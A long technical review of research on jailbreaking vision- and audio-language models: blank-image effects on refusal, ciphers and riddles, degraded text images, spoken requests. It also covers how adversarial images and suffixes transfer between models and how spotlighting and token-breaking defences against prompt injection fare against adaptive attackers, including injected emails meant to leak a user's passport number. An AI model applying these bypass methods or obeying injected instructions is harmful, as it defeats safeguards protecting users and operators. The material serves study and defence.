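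A model might refuse more because it has become stricter in general or because it has become better at recognising harm. Zhang and colleagues measured strictness with a formula from signal detection theory:

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)),

where H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A lower c means a stricter model. One version of LLaVA-1.5 7B refused 61.8% of harmful and 20.9% of harmless requests without an image, which gives a c of about 0.25. With the blank image it refused 29.3% and 4.8%, and c rose to about 1.10.

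The blank image clearly changed c in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and more lenient in seven. A photograph usually had about the same effect. Adding neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two.

Zhang and colleagues present this as a refutation of Li and colleagues, who had concluded that refusal depends primarily on the text of the request. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests and models. Both teams tested Qwen3-VL 8B on harmful requests and got almost the same result: a blank image raised refusals from about 97% to 98.5%. Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless requests that sound risky, which Li and colleagues did not, and the image raised refusals of these from 50.3% to 77.6%. Some models that Li and colleagues did not test were also much more sensitive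 to the image. MiMo-VL 7B, for example, refused 93.9% of harmful requests without an image and 69.6% with a blank one.

The fair baseline for a request written in an image is therefore the typed request with a blank image attached. Li and colleagues included that condition. Measured against it, writing the request in an image lowers refusals by 23.3 points instead of 13.3 for Qwen3-VL 2B, and by 10.1 points instead of 17.5 for GLM-4.1V.

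### Ciphers, riddles and composites

Attackers can also disguise a request so that the model has to work it out. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tests disguises that have both a text version and an image version. The cipher replaces each word of the request with a made-up word or a small symbol and includes a key to what each one stands for. The riddles leave out the harmful words and give analogies from which the model can infer them. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also targets. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded, using the best of five tries for the ciphers.

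| Model | Cipher, text | Cipher, image | Riddle, text | Riddle, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 62.3 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | – | 6.3 |

Azulay and colleagues emphasise the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, where the image cipher worked 15.1% of the time on a single try and the text cipher 4.4%. No other model had a gap nearly as large, and on two of them the text cipher did very slightly better. Text riddles worked more often than picture riddles on all five models tested with both, including Haiku. These results don't support a general rule that images get past safety training more easily. Azulay and colleagues attribute the riddle result to ambiguity, since models misunderstood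 the picture riddles more often. If so, picture riddles may become more effective as models get better at solving them.

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of an attack image from the effect of including any image. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.3% of 313 requests when they were sent as text alone, 0.0% when they came with an unrelated harmless picture, and 28.4% when they came with a composite image that scatters parts of the request among other pictures. Requests written plainly in an image succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attack that disguises the writing, for instance by mirroring it, succeeded 81% of the time on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude.

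The disguise therefore matters far more than the image itself, at least on GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues did not test these disguises in text, so their results don't show whether they would work as well there. Small changes to the composite can also have large effects. On Gemma 3 4B, two versions with different padding and borders succeeded 60% and 41% of the time.

### Text that is hard to read

A model may refuse fewer requests when they are hard to read, even if it still reads them correctly. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, tested this with 770 harmful requests placed in a role-play story. They rendered each one as an image at nine resolutions, from 15 to 300 dots per inch, and gave the images to ten models. Three language models judged the answers, and a person settled disagreements.

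The attack's success rate was near zero at the lowest resolutions, where the text was illegible. It peaked at intermediate resolutions and fell again when the text was sharp. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of the typed requests but with 42.9% of those shown as images at 60 dots per inch, where it could still transcribe 92% of the characters. Qwen3-VL 32B complied with 36.7% of the typed requests and 86.2% of the images. The image rates come from the resolution that worked best on each model, so they slightly overstate the attack's success.

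The role-play story contributed much of the effect, as the next table shows for two models. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Form of the request | Doubao Seed 1.6, plain | With role-play | Qwen3-VL 235B, plain | With role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0.0 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Sharp image | 3.5 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 35.1 |
| Degraded image | 9.2 | 47.1 | 11.7 | 67.4 |

Low-resolution images also produce fewer tokens, which might leave the model less computation for spotting harm. Song and colleagues ruled this out by padding the degraded images to the size of the sharp ones. The attack success rate hardly changed, at 42.1% on Doubao and 69.4% on Qwen3-VL.

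They call their explanation "cognitive overload", meaning that reading takes up capacity the model would otherwise use to check for harm. As evidence, they trained probes on typed requests to detect harmful content at each layer, then applied them to images. The probes detected harmful content in sharp images in early layers, but in degraded images only in later layers. This shows that detection is delayed, but not that reading and checking for harm compete for capacity. The model may just need more layers to read blurred letters, and finish only after the layers that normally trigger a refusal have run.

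The two studies of requests written in images found opposite effects from blurring. In Song and colleagues' tests, blurring raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from 8.1% to 64.9%, whereas heavy blur lowered it on all four models that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested. The strength of the blur probably does not explain the difference, because Balakrishnan and colleagues' heavy blur had a width of a quarter of the letter size, which is within Song and colleagues' range of about a fifth to a little over a third.

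Letter size doesn't explain the disagreement either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 42.9% of requests in Song and colleagues' 7.5-pixel letters (9-point type at 60 dots per inch), but with 10.5% in Balakrishnan and colleagues' 8-pixel letters. The prompts are a likelier cause, because when they were typed, Claude complied with 46.6% of one set and none of the other. Degrading the image may help an attacker mainly when the model would otherwise recognise and refuse the request. Song and colleagues also cropped their images tightly around the text, and their judges counted an approving attitude to a harmful request as a success.

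### Spoken requests

In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 520 harmful requests inside nested stories and delivered them as text, in a neutral synthetic voice, and in five speaking styles, such as commanding or friendly. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows success rates in percent, with two entries for neutral speech because the paper reports two different figures.

| Model | Text | Neutral speech | Styled speech |
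|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44.4 | 48.6 or 48.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.1 | 88.0 or 84.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 98.8 | 80.3 or 56.2 | 84.6 |

On GPT-4o Realtime, switching from text to a neutral voice raised the success rate by about four points, which could be chance with 520 requests. Changing the speaking style added more. The paper attributes the 57.9% to the commanding style, but in its detailed results that style scores 53.7%, and 57.9% is the best of the five. Choosing the best style afterwards exaggerates the benefit a little, though all five did better than the neutral voice on these requests. Delivery made almost no difference for requests without a story around them. An urgent tone raised their success rate on GPT-4o Realtime from 1.0% to 1.6%.

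Qwen2.5-Omni looks safer when requests are spoken than when they are written, but refusals explain little of the difference. Yu and colleagues found that the model refused in only 13.1% of failed spoken attacks. In the rest, it stopped early, repeated itself endlessly, or did both. A version that handled speech more reliably might comply more often.

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested ten open models on 100 spoken requests. They had no text condition, but success varied widely with the form of the speech. Plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1% of the time, and requests inside a story 37.6%. Repeated tries with different languages, accents, emotions and speaking rates reached 45.8%, though this counts a request as successful if any try worked. A filter that detects harmful speech cut the success of directly worded jailbreaks from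 17.6% to 0.4%, but repeated tries still reached 44.1%. The filter also raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 30.7%.

### Misled answers

Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, studied wrong answers rather than failures to refuse. They asked models multiple-choice questions about videos and planted the same wrong answer in the typed prompt, in added speech or in on-screen text. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the planted one on WorldSense, a set of questions that draw on both sound and picture. The first column gives the same percentage without an attack.

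| Model | No attack | Typed | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 17.7 | 76.9 | 60.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.6 | 36.6 | 48.3 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5 | 53.8 | 43.4 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 | 46.6 | 32.2 | 41.0 |

Typed text was the strongest channel for two models, and on-screen text was the strongest for the other two. The strongest channel also varied with the task. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to name an object seen in a video, none of the three channels misled it more than 1.6% of the time. The planted sentence in that task named an object, whereas on WorldSense it stated the answer outright. Spoken attacks had almost no effect on PandaGPT, an older model. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to its poor understanding of speech.

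### Safety training, reading ability or the encoder

In several cases, images or speech seem safer because the model reads the input poorly. This explanation fits the 6-pixel letters, the picture riddles, PandaGPT and most of Qwen2.5-Omni's failures. It does not explain why GPT-4o resisted requests written clearly in images. Enlarging the letters beyond about 10 pixels did not make the attacks more successful, and Chen and colleagues describe the attacks' zero success rate against GPT-4o on such images as genuine refusal.

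The blank-image results suggest that the encoder matters, since any picture adds vectors to the model's input. When Zhang and colleagues stopped MiMo-VL from attending to the blank image, its refusals of harmful requests rose back from 67.9% to 96.0%. They also measured the average change that the image made to one internal vector in Qwen3-VL 8B, then added that change while the model processed requests without an image. This raised refusals of harmless requests from 44 to 65 out of 100, about half the effect of a real image.

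But the encoder cannot determine whether an image makes a model stricter or more lenient. With the same weights and encoder, InternVL3.5 8B became more lenient when its reasoning mode was off and slightly stricter when it was on. The Instruct version of Qwen3-VL 8B became stricter and the Thinking version more lenient. Two versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B with different fine-tuning also moved in opposite directions. The direction evidently depends on training and on how the model produces its answer.

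Other evidence suggests that models refuse images largely through what they learned from text. Li and colleagues searched each model for individual neurons that drive refusal and found 48 to 130 for typed requests but no more than nine for pictures. Disabling the text neurons also reduced refusals for every kind of image. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) strengthened refusals of harmful images and videos using directions learned from text alone. The method first had to correct for a general offset between the internal vectors of text and those of other inputs, which otherwise caused models to refuse harmless requests. Models therefore seem able to apply refusals learned from text to images, but an image can shift their internal vectors enough to make those refusals unreliable. This mismatched generalization is milder than it would be if models had no safety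 training for images at all.

If models can read a harmful request in an image but fail to recognise it as harmful, turning the image into text first should help. Song and colleagues told models to transcribe the image, judge whether the text was harmful, and only then answer. The attack success rate on Qwen3-VL fell from 67.4% to 4%, and the models refused none of 300 harmless document questions, though their answers became about twice as long. The improvement may not be due to transcription, because the instruction also told the models to check for harm, and Song and colleagues did not test that part alone.

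A filter on the model's answers does not need to handle different input channels, because the answers are text however the request arrived. Azulay and colleagues found that a small classifier with 0.6 billion parameters flagged most of the harmful answers that the image cipher drew from the model and rarely flagged refusals. They did not test it against an attacker who also asked the model to encode its answer, as in the older Base64 attacks.

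## Whether attacks transfer between models that read input differently

Someone who cannot get a model's weights can build an attack on an open model and use it against the closed one. This has long worked with altered images against image classifiers. It has also worked with text: GCG suffixes found on open chat models jailbroke GPT-4 and Claude 2. But the largest attempt to build jailbreak images that transfer from one vision-language model to others mostly failed.

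### Images that jailbreak only one model

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Most came from the Prismatic suite. Each Prismatic model has a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors, a small connector network that adapts these vectors for the language model, and a language model that reads them together with the text. The suite combines many encoders and language models, so the researchers could vary one part at a time. They adjusted an image until the model gave harmful answers to many different requests, and Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

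Image attacks on 30 vision-language models, each targeting a single model, all succeeded in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Three more images, each built against eight models at once, jailbroke all eight targets but no other models. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

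Attack images did transfer between very closely related models. Four models started from identical weights and differed only in how much extra training data they received. An image built on one of them raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was built on. Transfer also weakened as a single model kept training. An image built after one pass through the data produced a score of about 40% after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack.

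Attacking eight closely related models together produced images that transferred almost fully to a ninth. But none transferred to a model whose connector had been trained alone before the language model was trained with it, which suggests that the connector matters a great deal. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that transferable images are impossible.

### Two networks that compute the same function

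Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack fails to transfer depends on where it acts. In their account, data-space attacks, which change the raw input, can transfer, but representation-space attacks, which change vectors inside the model, transfer only if the two models arrange their vectors similarly.

Their proof starts with a network that turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers and reads off its answer with weights w:

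f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network computes the same function using different internal vectors. An invertible matrix Q relates the two networks:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw.

Suppose an attacker adds δ to the raw input. The second network's answer is

w̃ · φ̃(x + δ) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x + δ) = f(x + δ),

which is exactly the first network's answer, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds δ to the internal vector, the first network's answer changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These are equal only if Q happens to preserve the effect of δ on the readout.

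For example, let the vectors have two entries and let Q swap them. The first network's answer is the first entry, and the second network's answer is the second entry. Adding 1 to the first entry raises the first network's answer by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The strongest attack of a given size on the first network points along w. Its transfer ratio R is the change it causes in the second network divided by the change in the first, and equals the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. R averages zero, and half the time it is negative, so the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Its typical size is

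E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH)).

At H = 4,096, the width of many models with about 8 billion parameters, the average size of R is about 0.012, so the effect on the second network is roughly 1% of the effect on the first. This average falls only as 1/√H. The chance of a large ratio falls exponentially with H, though the paper's heading applies that rate to the harm itself. At this width, the paper's bound puts the chance that R is above 0.1 or below −0.1 at less than three in a billion.

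The proof also shows that rotating a model's internal vectors without changing its function does not protect against attacks through typed text or uploaded images. It would stop only attacks that insert vectors directly, which a remote attacker normally cannot do.

The half of the proof about data-space attacks is true almost by definition, because identical functions give the same output on every input. Real models agree mainly on ordinary inputs, so they may respond differently to attacks. Acting on the raw input is not enough to make an attack transfer. In one of Stevinson and colleagues' toy settings, only 5% of data-space attacks transferred.

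### Tests on classifiers, language models and vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. They looked for a single change that would make a classifier assign 20 images from one class to another class. Pixel changes were about as effective on the other classifiers as on the attacked one, or slightly less so. Changes to the vectors at deeper layers fooled the attacked classifier but rarely the others. Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks' vectors had not yet diverged much.

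For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are vectors that an attacker places before the request and can adjust without matching any real token. They built prompts of 80 vectors on eight models, divided into three groups so that models in the same group used vectors of the same length. A prompt built on one model almost never worked on the others in its group. Success on the attacked models varied widely between runs, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the test can show.

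They then fine-tuned one 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three different datasets and saved copies during training, giving 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred well between these models, often with no loss of attack success.

Two measures of similarity help explain the difference. Cosine similarity, which directly compares two models' vectors for the same text, was above 0.9 for the related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two models agree on which texts are similar, was above 0.99 for the related models but also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independently developed models. Rotating all of a model's vectors does not change CKA, so two networks related by a random rotation would score perfectly, even though representation-space attacks almost never transferred between them. Cosine similarity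 is therefore more relevant to this theory.

In the next experiment, the researchers built GCG text suffixes against two of 16 Prismatic models at a time and tested them on the other 14. Success on those 14 ranged from 0% to 100%, and was apparently higher on models that shared a language model with the attacked pair. The vision encoder made little difference, as one would expect without any image input. The experiment shows that text attacks can transfer between models where image attacks had failed, but it provides little evidence about image attacks.

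Finally, they produced "image" attacks that did transfer. The attacker adjusted the vectors that the connector had made from an image, rather than its pixels, to suit the language model alone. To upload such an attack, someone would first have to find a picture that produces the adjusted vectors.

In their abstract, Gupta and colleagues attribute this success to similar vectors at the connector's output, but they found no pair of models with similar vectors there. When two models shared a language model, their vectors became similar only in its last layer. More likely, the language models responded alike to the inserted vectors, even though the connectors would never have produced similar vectors from the same picture.

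### Is an image a representation-space input?

Gupta and colleagues' theory applies to the earlier failures only if an uploaded image counts as a representation-space input. They argue that text is the natural data of a vision-language model, and that an image acts more like a disturbance to the model's internal activity.

Calling the images representation-space inputs is hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions. An attacker who edits pixels changes x, and the encoder and connector are part of φ. The paper also counts pixel changes as data-space attacks when the target is a classifier. The connector may well be why the images failed to transfer, but that would mean only that models with different connectors respond differently to strange images, which can be explained without the representation-space label.

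Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested another explanation, which is that an image gives the attacker far more freedom than a short suffix does. That freedom lets a search find an image that exploits the quirks of one model, or of eight, without finding a weakness that other models share. If so, restricting the search should make images transfer better.

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) built a single attack image on Qwen2-VL 7B and tested it on five other open models. It succeeded on an average of 52.2% of AdvBench requests, compared with 6.0% without an attack. During the search for this image, they randomly moved, turned and resized it, penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and rewarded answers close in meaning to the target instead of requiring its exact words.

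The attack also reworded the text prompt, so part of the increase could come from the wording. Cui and colleagues tested this on four of the five models. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Qwen2-VL (attacked) | Qwen-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | GLM-4.1V | LLaVA 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt, no image | 10.2 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 91.2 |
| With an unrestricted image | 63.3 | 27.7 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 80.0 |
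| With the restricted image | 72.7 | 71.9 | 35.8 | 30.0 | 92.9 |

The wording alone explains nearly all of the attack's success on LLaVA. On the other three unattacked models, the average success rate is 4.3% with the wording alone, 13.1% with an unrestricted image and 45.9% with the full method. The restricted image clearly contributed a great deal, although two of the three models come from the same developer as the attacked one.

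On three closed models, the full attack raised the success rate from 20.0% to 32.3% on an easier set of requests. Cui and colleagues don't report the effect of the wording alone in this test, so the image's share of that smaller gain is unknown.

The unrestricted image looked like noise, while the restricted one contained letter-like shapes. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer because vision-language models generally learn to read text in pictures. Gupta and colleagues could reply that letter-like shapes are closer to data than noise is, but this can't explain the transfer if "data" is defined as images that different models respond to alike. The result fits better with the idea that attacks transfer when they rely on something all the models have learned.

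### Text models with different tokenizers

A text attack can also transfer between models with different tokenizers, because they accept the same strings. GCG computes gradients over one model's vocabulary, which makes it awkward to use on several of these models at once. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, avoid this problem with a search that doesn't use gradients. It swaps tokens in a suffix at random and keeps the version that makes the models used in the search most likely to begin a compliant answer. Each model reads the suffix through its own tokenizer. For each request, the attacker then sends up to 20 of the best suffixes to a closed model.

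| Models used in the search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3 | 14.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen | 70.7 | 9.8 | 22.0 |
| Llama 2 and Vicuna | 70.7 | 12.2 | 34.1 |
| Vicuna and Qwen | 78.0 | 12.2 | 34.1 |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9 | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |

Based on these success rates (in percent), a different tokenizer does not reliably stop an adversarial suffix made for another model. The target models are old, and GPT-4 Turbo resisted most of the attacks.

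Nurlanov and colleagues call searching across tokenizers "the key driver of transferability". Their evidence is that replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 in the group of three models raised success on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%. The percentages fit a test set of 41 requests, so this is a rise from five requests to nine. The same replacement lowered success on GPT-3.5 from 34 requests to 25 and on Gemini from 21 to 17. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't explain why the change raised success on one and lowered it on the other.

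Another comparison also gives the claim little support. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2 and shares its tokenizer, while Qwen has a different one. Attacks found by searching on Vicuna and Qwen succeeded on three more requests against GPT-3.5 than attacks found on Vicuna and Llama 2, and on no more against the other two targets. Adding more models to the search generally helped, but that could be due to their different training rather than their different tokenizers.

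The tokenizers also overlap more on these suffixes than in their full vocabularies. On average, 49.0% of one model's vocabulary also appears in another's, but when two models split the same suffix, an average of 84.0% of one model's tokens also appear in the other's split. The figure is 81.1% for suffixes found on a single model, so searching on several models at once added only about three points. Ordinary English might match just as well, because vocabularies contain many rare entries, while common words and fragments are likely to appear in most of them. Nurlanov and colleagues do not report a figure for ordinary English.

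This limits what the study can show about larger changes of encoder. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen split the suffixes from the group searches identically, so the input representation barely changes when an attack is transferred between them. The study did not include a byte-level model, which would receive none of the shared multi-letter tokens.

Results for different suffix lengths support the explanation based on the attacker's freedom. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the attacked Llama 2 model, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Longer suffixes probably fit the attacked model too closely, as unrestricted images do.

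Earlier work had less success copying suffixes directly to another model, and used them as starting points for a further search. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first searched for a suffix that made one model begin its answer without refusing, then continued the search on a second model. When the search on Llama 2 started from a suffix found on Mistral, which has a different tokenizer, the attack succeeded on 28.9% of test requests, compared with 19.5% for an ordinary GCG search with the same total number of steps. Running both stages on Llama 2 did better, at 39.0%, so part of the improvement comes from searching in two stages. Still, a suffix that fails when copied to another model may save work for an attacker who can continue the search on that model.

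### Typed jailbreaks read aloud

Moving from text to speech changes the input much more than changing the tokenizer. If a system transcribes speech, its language model can stay the same, but an attack must still work after being spoken and transcribed. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested typed jailbreaks this way using synthetic speech. The table shows the share of requests that each model did not refuse when the attacks were built on that same model. AutoDAN's prompts are readable sentences, while GCG's suffixes are mostly fragments.

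| Model | GCG, typed | GCG, spoken | AutoDAN, typed | AutoDAN, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.592 | 0.020 | 0.540 | 0.300 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.656 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.412 | 0.100 | 0.884 | 0.880 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.780 | 0.520 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

GCG lost most of its effect on three of the four models because transcription garbled much of its text. The word error rate, which is the number of missing, added and wrong words in the transcript divided by the number of words in the original, was often above 0.75 for GCG and a variant of it. It was below 0.05 for AutoDAN, whose results hardly changed except on Llama. The suffix may contribute little to Mistral's relatively high score for spoken GCG, because Maddula found that Mistral 7B answered most plain harmful requests anyway.

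Transcription is a lossy encoding, and here it removed most of what made GCG suffixes work. Readable jailbreaks survived it because a transcriber that removed them would also remove ordinary speech. An attacker who knows the system transcribes speech would therefore use readable jailbreaks.

### Failed transfer and robustness

A failed transfer attack shows only that certain inputs chosen to fool one model do not fool another. To be robust, the second model must also withstand inputs that an attacker finds by searching on it directly. The vision-language models in Schaeffer and colleagues' study resisted almost every image transferred from another model, but direct attacks succeeded against every model on which the researchers tried them. Likewise, Chameleon's codebook stopped one version of Rando and colleagues' image attack but not another.

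A defence aimed specifically at transfer shows the same gap. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) trained models so that their internal vectors for harmful requests became less similar to those of a second, frozen model, and left the tokenizers unchanged. Across five defended models, transferred GCG attacks succeeded at most 1.1% of the time. On Mistral, they had succeeded 36% of the time before the training.

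Testing only with borrowed attacks would have made all five defended models look nearly immune, but new attacks built on those models had mixed results. New GCG suffixes succeeded on no more than 2% of requests, so the defence did more than block old strings. But attacks that adjusted the input vectors directly succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. TAP, which rewrites a request in ordinary language, succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 3, down from 50%.

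It is also doubtful that the less similar vectors caused the drop in transfer. The training included a separate term that pushed the model to refuse harmful requests. When Wertheizer and colleagues removed only the similarity term when training Mistral, transferred attacks succeeded 0% of the time. The model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound risky also rose by 32 percentage points, so the similarity term seems to have reduced needless refusals more than it blocked attacks.

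In their survey of undefended models, similarity seems an even less reliable guide to transfer. The rank correlation between CKA and the success of GCG transfer was 0.91 within model families but −0.34 between them. Different families often use different tokenizers, so CKA fails to predict transfer in the cases most relevant to a change of encoder.

Failed transfer still helps defenders somewhat, because it can force an attacker to find the target's weights, a closely related model, or a way to search using only the target's answers. Closely related models are often easy to find, because many companies fine-tune public models. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports high success rates for images built on a public vision-language model and sent to privately fine-tuned versions of it, with help from a reworded prompt. An attacker who can query the target freely may not need transfer at all.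 Hughes and colleagues randomly changed typed requests to GPT-4o and eventually succeeded on most of them, without using any model's weights.

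## Prompt injection: marking, encoding and rotating untrusted text

Prompt injection can succeed even when the model reads its input correctly. The model wrongly follows an instruction hidden in, for example, a CV or an email, written by someone with no authority to give it.

A finer encoder can't separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. A recruiter might type "approve this application", and a candidate might put the same three words in a CV. An encoder φ that takes only the words as input maps both to the same φ(x), whether it produces subwords, bytes or pixels. The network then has to infer the source from the surrounding text, some of which the attacker may have written.

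Researchers have therefore tried to represent untrusted text differently from instructions. The network receives φ(x, r), where r labels the source of each piece of text. The application usually knows r, because its own software fetched the CV or the email.

### Marks in the text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, put the label into the text itself. In each of their three methods, the operator alters the untrusted text and instructs the model how to recognise it and not to obey it. Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the text. Marking puts a symbol throughout the text, for instance in place of every space, so "it is lower" becomes "it^is^lower". Encoding converts the whole text to a code such as Base64, in which "it is lower" becomes "aXQgaXMgbG93ZXI=".

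The test used 1,000 generated documents containing variants of one simple attack, which told the model to drop its task and answer with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the attack succeeded on roughly 50% to 60% of them. A warning alone hardly helped. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, marking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rates were 8.0% with marking and 1.8% with encoding.

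The encoding results need caution because GPT-3.5 Turbo also did much worse on ordinary tasks when the text was encoded. It may have resisted injected instructions because it could not read them, just as its poor reading of Base64 protected it from Wei and colleagues' jailbreak. GPT-4 read encoded text well, and Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for models at least that capable. Marking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks.

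Replacing spaces with a mark leaves text without spaces unmarked. An attacker who learns the delimiters can also write them into a document, which is why *Semantic Overlays* (2026) calls prompt defences "forgeable text". Hines and colleagues suggest drawing a new mark at random for each request. An attacker then has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing a mark of k symbols drawn from a set of N, or 1 in 3.2 million for five symbols drawn from twenty.

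An attacker cannot forge a secret mark, but the model may still obey text it could recognise as untrusted. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) points out that added markers leave the injected instruction "semantically intact". In its tests on Llama 3 8B, the strongest prompt-based defence lowered attack success from 24.1% to 12.1% on one dataset but raised it from 17.2% to 26.6% on another.

### Broken tokens in Gemini

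*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) tested a variant of marking on Google's models. It inserted a control token after every eight characters of an untrusted email. The attacks tried to make the model send the user's passport number to the attacker. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, marking reduced the success rates of three kinds of attack from 82–98% to at most 3%.

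Shi and colleagues varied the settings and concluded that the defence worked mainly by interrupting the tokenization of the attack phrases. A control token in the middle of a word forces the tokenizer to encode the word as unfamiliar fragments. If they are right, more of the protection comes from disrupting the injected instruction than from showing the model where the instruction came from. The model still summarised harmless emails as well as before, so the disruption did not make text unreadable to the model.

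Hines and colleagues explained marking as a signal of the text's source. But their marking also changes the tokens, because GPT tokenizers usually store a word together with the space before it. Either the signal or the changed tokens could therefore explain their results.

Shi and colleagues expect the defence to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where one character can carry the meaning of a word and there may be no multi-character token to break. They did not test this prediction, but they did translate English attacks into four languages and try them on an undefended Gemini 2.0. Translation weakened 74% of the attacks but strengthened some that had been weak, with the largest increases in strength in Chinese.

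By the same reasoning, marking might protect a byte-level model less, because such a model has no multi-letter tokens to break, although the marks could still move its patch boundaries. Zhuo and colleagues found that large subword models handle fragmented words well, so marking may give them little protection too.

### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested Spotlighting on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for models that use tools. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The successful attacks did not differ measurably in kind from those that work on undefended models. Marking had blocked particular attacks but left the model vulnerable to others of the same kind.

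Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much computing an attack would need. Their 95% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a casual attacker would succeed.

Shi and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0 using calendar entries. They tested two attacks, one that adds a string of odd tokens and another, TAP, that uses ordinary language. Without a defence, the first succeeded 98.6% of the time and TAP succeeded 100% of the time. The table shows success rates in percent.

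| Defence | Odd tokens, fixed | Odd tokens, adaptive | Readable, fixed | Readable, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | 13.0 | 64.8 | 75.2 | 82.2 |
| Paraphrasing by another model | 17.6 | 4.8 | 77.4 | 95.2 |
| Warning after the untrusted text | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| Check that never receives the untrusted text | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Paraphrasing is a lossy encoding, and like transcribing speech, it removed most of what made the odd tokens work but preserved readable instructions. The adaptive search with odd tokens did worse than the fixed attack, a result Shi and colleagues compare to the problem of obfuscated gradients.

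The two most successful defences left the representation of the untrusted text unchanged. One was a warning to the model not to reveal private information, which could also block a user who wants to share it. The other was a check that compared the model's planned action with the user's request alone, so it could miss an attack whose goal resembles that request.

### Rotating the vectors

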